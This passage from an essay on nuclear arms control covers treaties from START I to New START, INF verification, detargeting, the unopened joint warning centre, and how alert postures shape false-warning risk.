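| 1991 | START I | Limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| 1991 | Bombers taken off alert | Ended the constant readiness of American nuclear bombers | Never formally reversed |
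| 1993 | START II | Would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads | Never took effect |
| 1994 | Detargeting | Removed the two countries from each other's everyday missile targets | Crews can undo it almost at once |
| 2000 | Joint warning centre | Would have let officers compare warning data in Moscow | Never opened |
| 2010 | New START | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

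The INF Treaty is good evidence for the view that the danger is political. Negotiations began in 1981, and Soviet delegates walked out in 1983 when the first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany. The two countries reached an agreement in 1987, after Gorbachev accepted much larger cuts on the Soviet side and agreed to let foreign inspectors into Soviet bases. Satellites could photograph missile bases just as well in 1983 as in 1987, so they cannot explain why the talks succeeded. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The destroyed American missiles included every Pershing II, whose short flight time had worried Soviet leaders.

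Engineering still helped to put the agreement into practice. The Soviet Union was allowed to keep building a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors installed an X-ray machine outside the factory at Votkinsk to examine what left it. The machine could distinguish between the two missiles, but the Americans could use it only because the Soviet government had let them install it.

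From 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a cruise missile that violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The American government trusted its own evidence but could not persuade Russia to give up the missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that American bombers would stand down from alert, along with 450 older Minuteman missiles. The bombers had been on alert since the 1950s, and crews stood them down within about a day. Gorbachev announced similar steps the following week. These changes involved no treaty, inspections or new equipment. American crews would no longer have been waiting beside nuclear-armed bombers during a false alarm like that of June 1980.

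Better relations allowed both governments to relax, but they did not begin with the missiles. Those that remained on alert, unlike the bombers, could not be called back if they were launched on a false warning.

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. This detargeting was a small improvement, because an American missile launched by accident would then probably have fallen into the ocean. But crews can restore the wartime targets in seconds or minutes, and neither government can check the other's settings. The agreement offers no protection if leaders believe a false warning, because the order to launch would also restore the targets.

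The joint warning centre could have reduced that danger, and there is some evidence that it would have worked. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado, in case the change of date caused a computer fault and a false alarm. While it was open, American satellites detected short-range missiles that Russian forces fired at Chechnya, and no crisis followed. The obstacles to the permanent centre were legal and political rather than technical. It stalled over taxes and legal liability, and worsening relations later made it less likely to open.

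### The fall in warheads and the end of the treaties

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in the mid-2020s. (Hellman put the US arsenal at 30,000 warheads and the Soviet arsenal at 20,000, but later estimates give the Soviet Union the larger arsenal.) If each warhead has the same small chance of an accident or theft, this fall reduces the total risk by more than 80%. It reduces the risk from false warnings much less, because about 2,000 warheads remain ready to launch at short notice and one mistaken order could launch hundreds of them.

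The arms cuts that Russia and the United States made have outlasted the good relations that produced them. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, relations were about as bad as in the early 1980s, but the two countries' combined arsenals were roughly a sixth of their peak size. Dismantled missiles cannot go back on alert when relations deteriorate, whereas operators can restore a missile's targets in seconds. Destroying weapons was therefore the most durable way governments reduced the danger in the good years.

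The treaties did not last as well. In June 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences so that it could build interceptors against countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple-warhead missiles in silos, which are both dangerous and tempting to attack. Wiesner and York had warned that a successful defence could be destabilising because it might leave a rival unable to retaliate. The American interceptors were far from able to stop a Russian attack, but Russia objected because later ones might. In May 2025 Russia and China made the same kind of objection to Golden Dome.

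Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Apart from some gaps between agreements, this was the first time since 1972 that no treaty limiting the largest arsenals was in force or pending. China, which had more than 600 warheads by then, had never been part of these treaties. Even if Washington and Moscow returned to friendly relations, both would still have to consider China's forces.

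When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under the more modest 1988 agreement. The notices take little effort and give neither side an advantage, so they require much less trust than a limit on weapons. Schelling had expected that enemies could cooperate on measures like this.

### What neither politics nor devices changed

Hostility is not the whole cause of the danger, because most of the alert missiles stayed on alert in the 1990s, when the two governments were on better terms than at any time since 1945. The Norwegian rocket caused its alarm in those years. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) describes a danger to Moscow that night much like the one it would have faced in the Cold War. A single missile from an American submarine could have delivered eight nuclear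 bombs there within 15 minutes.

Planners keep such forces ready partly because a government can become hostile in a year, while a new missile or submarine takes a decade to build. They therefore prepare for what a rival could do as well as for what it wants. Military organisations also tend to keep doing what they have trained to do. Neither explanation requires much fear, so the political argument is incomplete. Governments that are less afraid can slow their forces down, but someone still has to make them do so.

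The flight time of a missile has not changed either, and no agreement can change it for the missiles that remain. Governments can only change what they need to do within that time. Borning reports that Bruce Blair suggested one such change in the 1980s. Under a policy of "no immediate second use", an American president would not authorise retaliation for 24 hours after a Soviet attack. Submarines could survive that long, but it was uncertain whether the command system could also survive to send them an order.

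That proposal combines the two approaches. Engineers would have to build communications that could last a day under attack, and leaders would have to decide to wait and have the forces train for the delay. The United States could do both without trusting Russia or asking for its agreement, because delaying the response gives an attacker nothing to gain if the forces are sure to survive. Presidents have had such forces, in missile submarines, since the 1960s but have kept the option of launching on warning.
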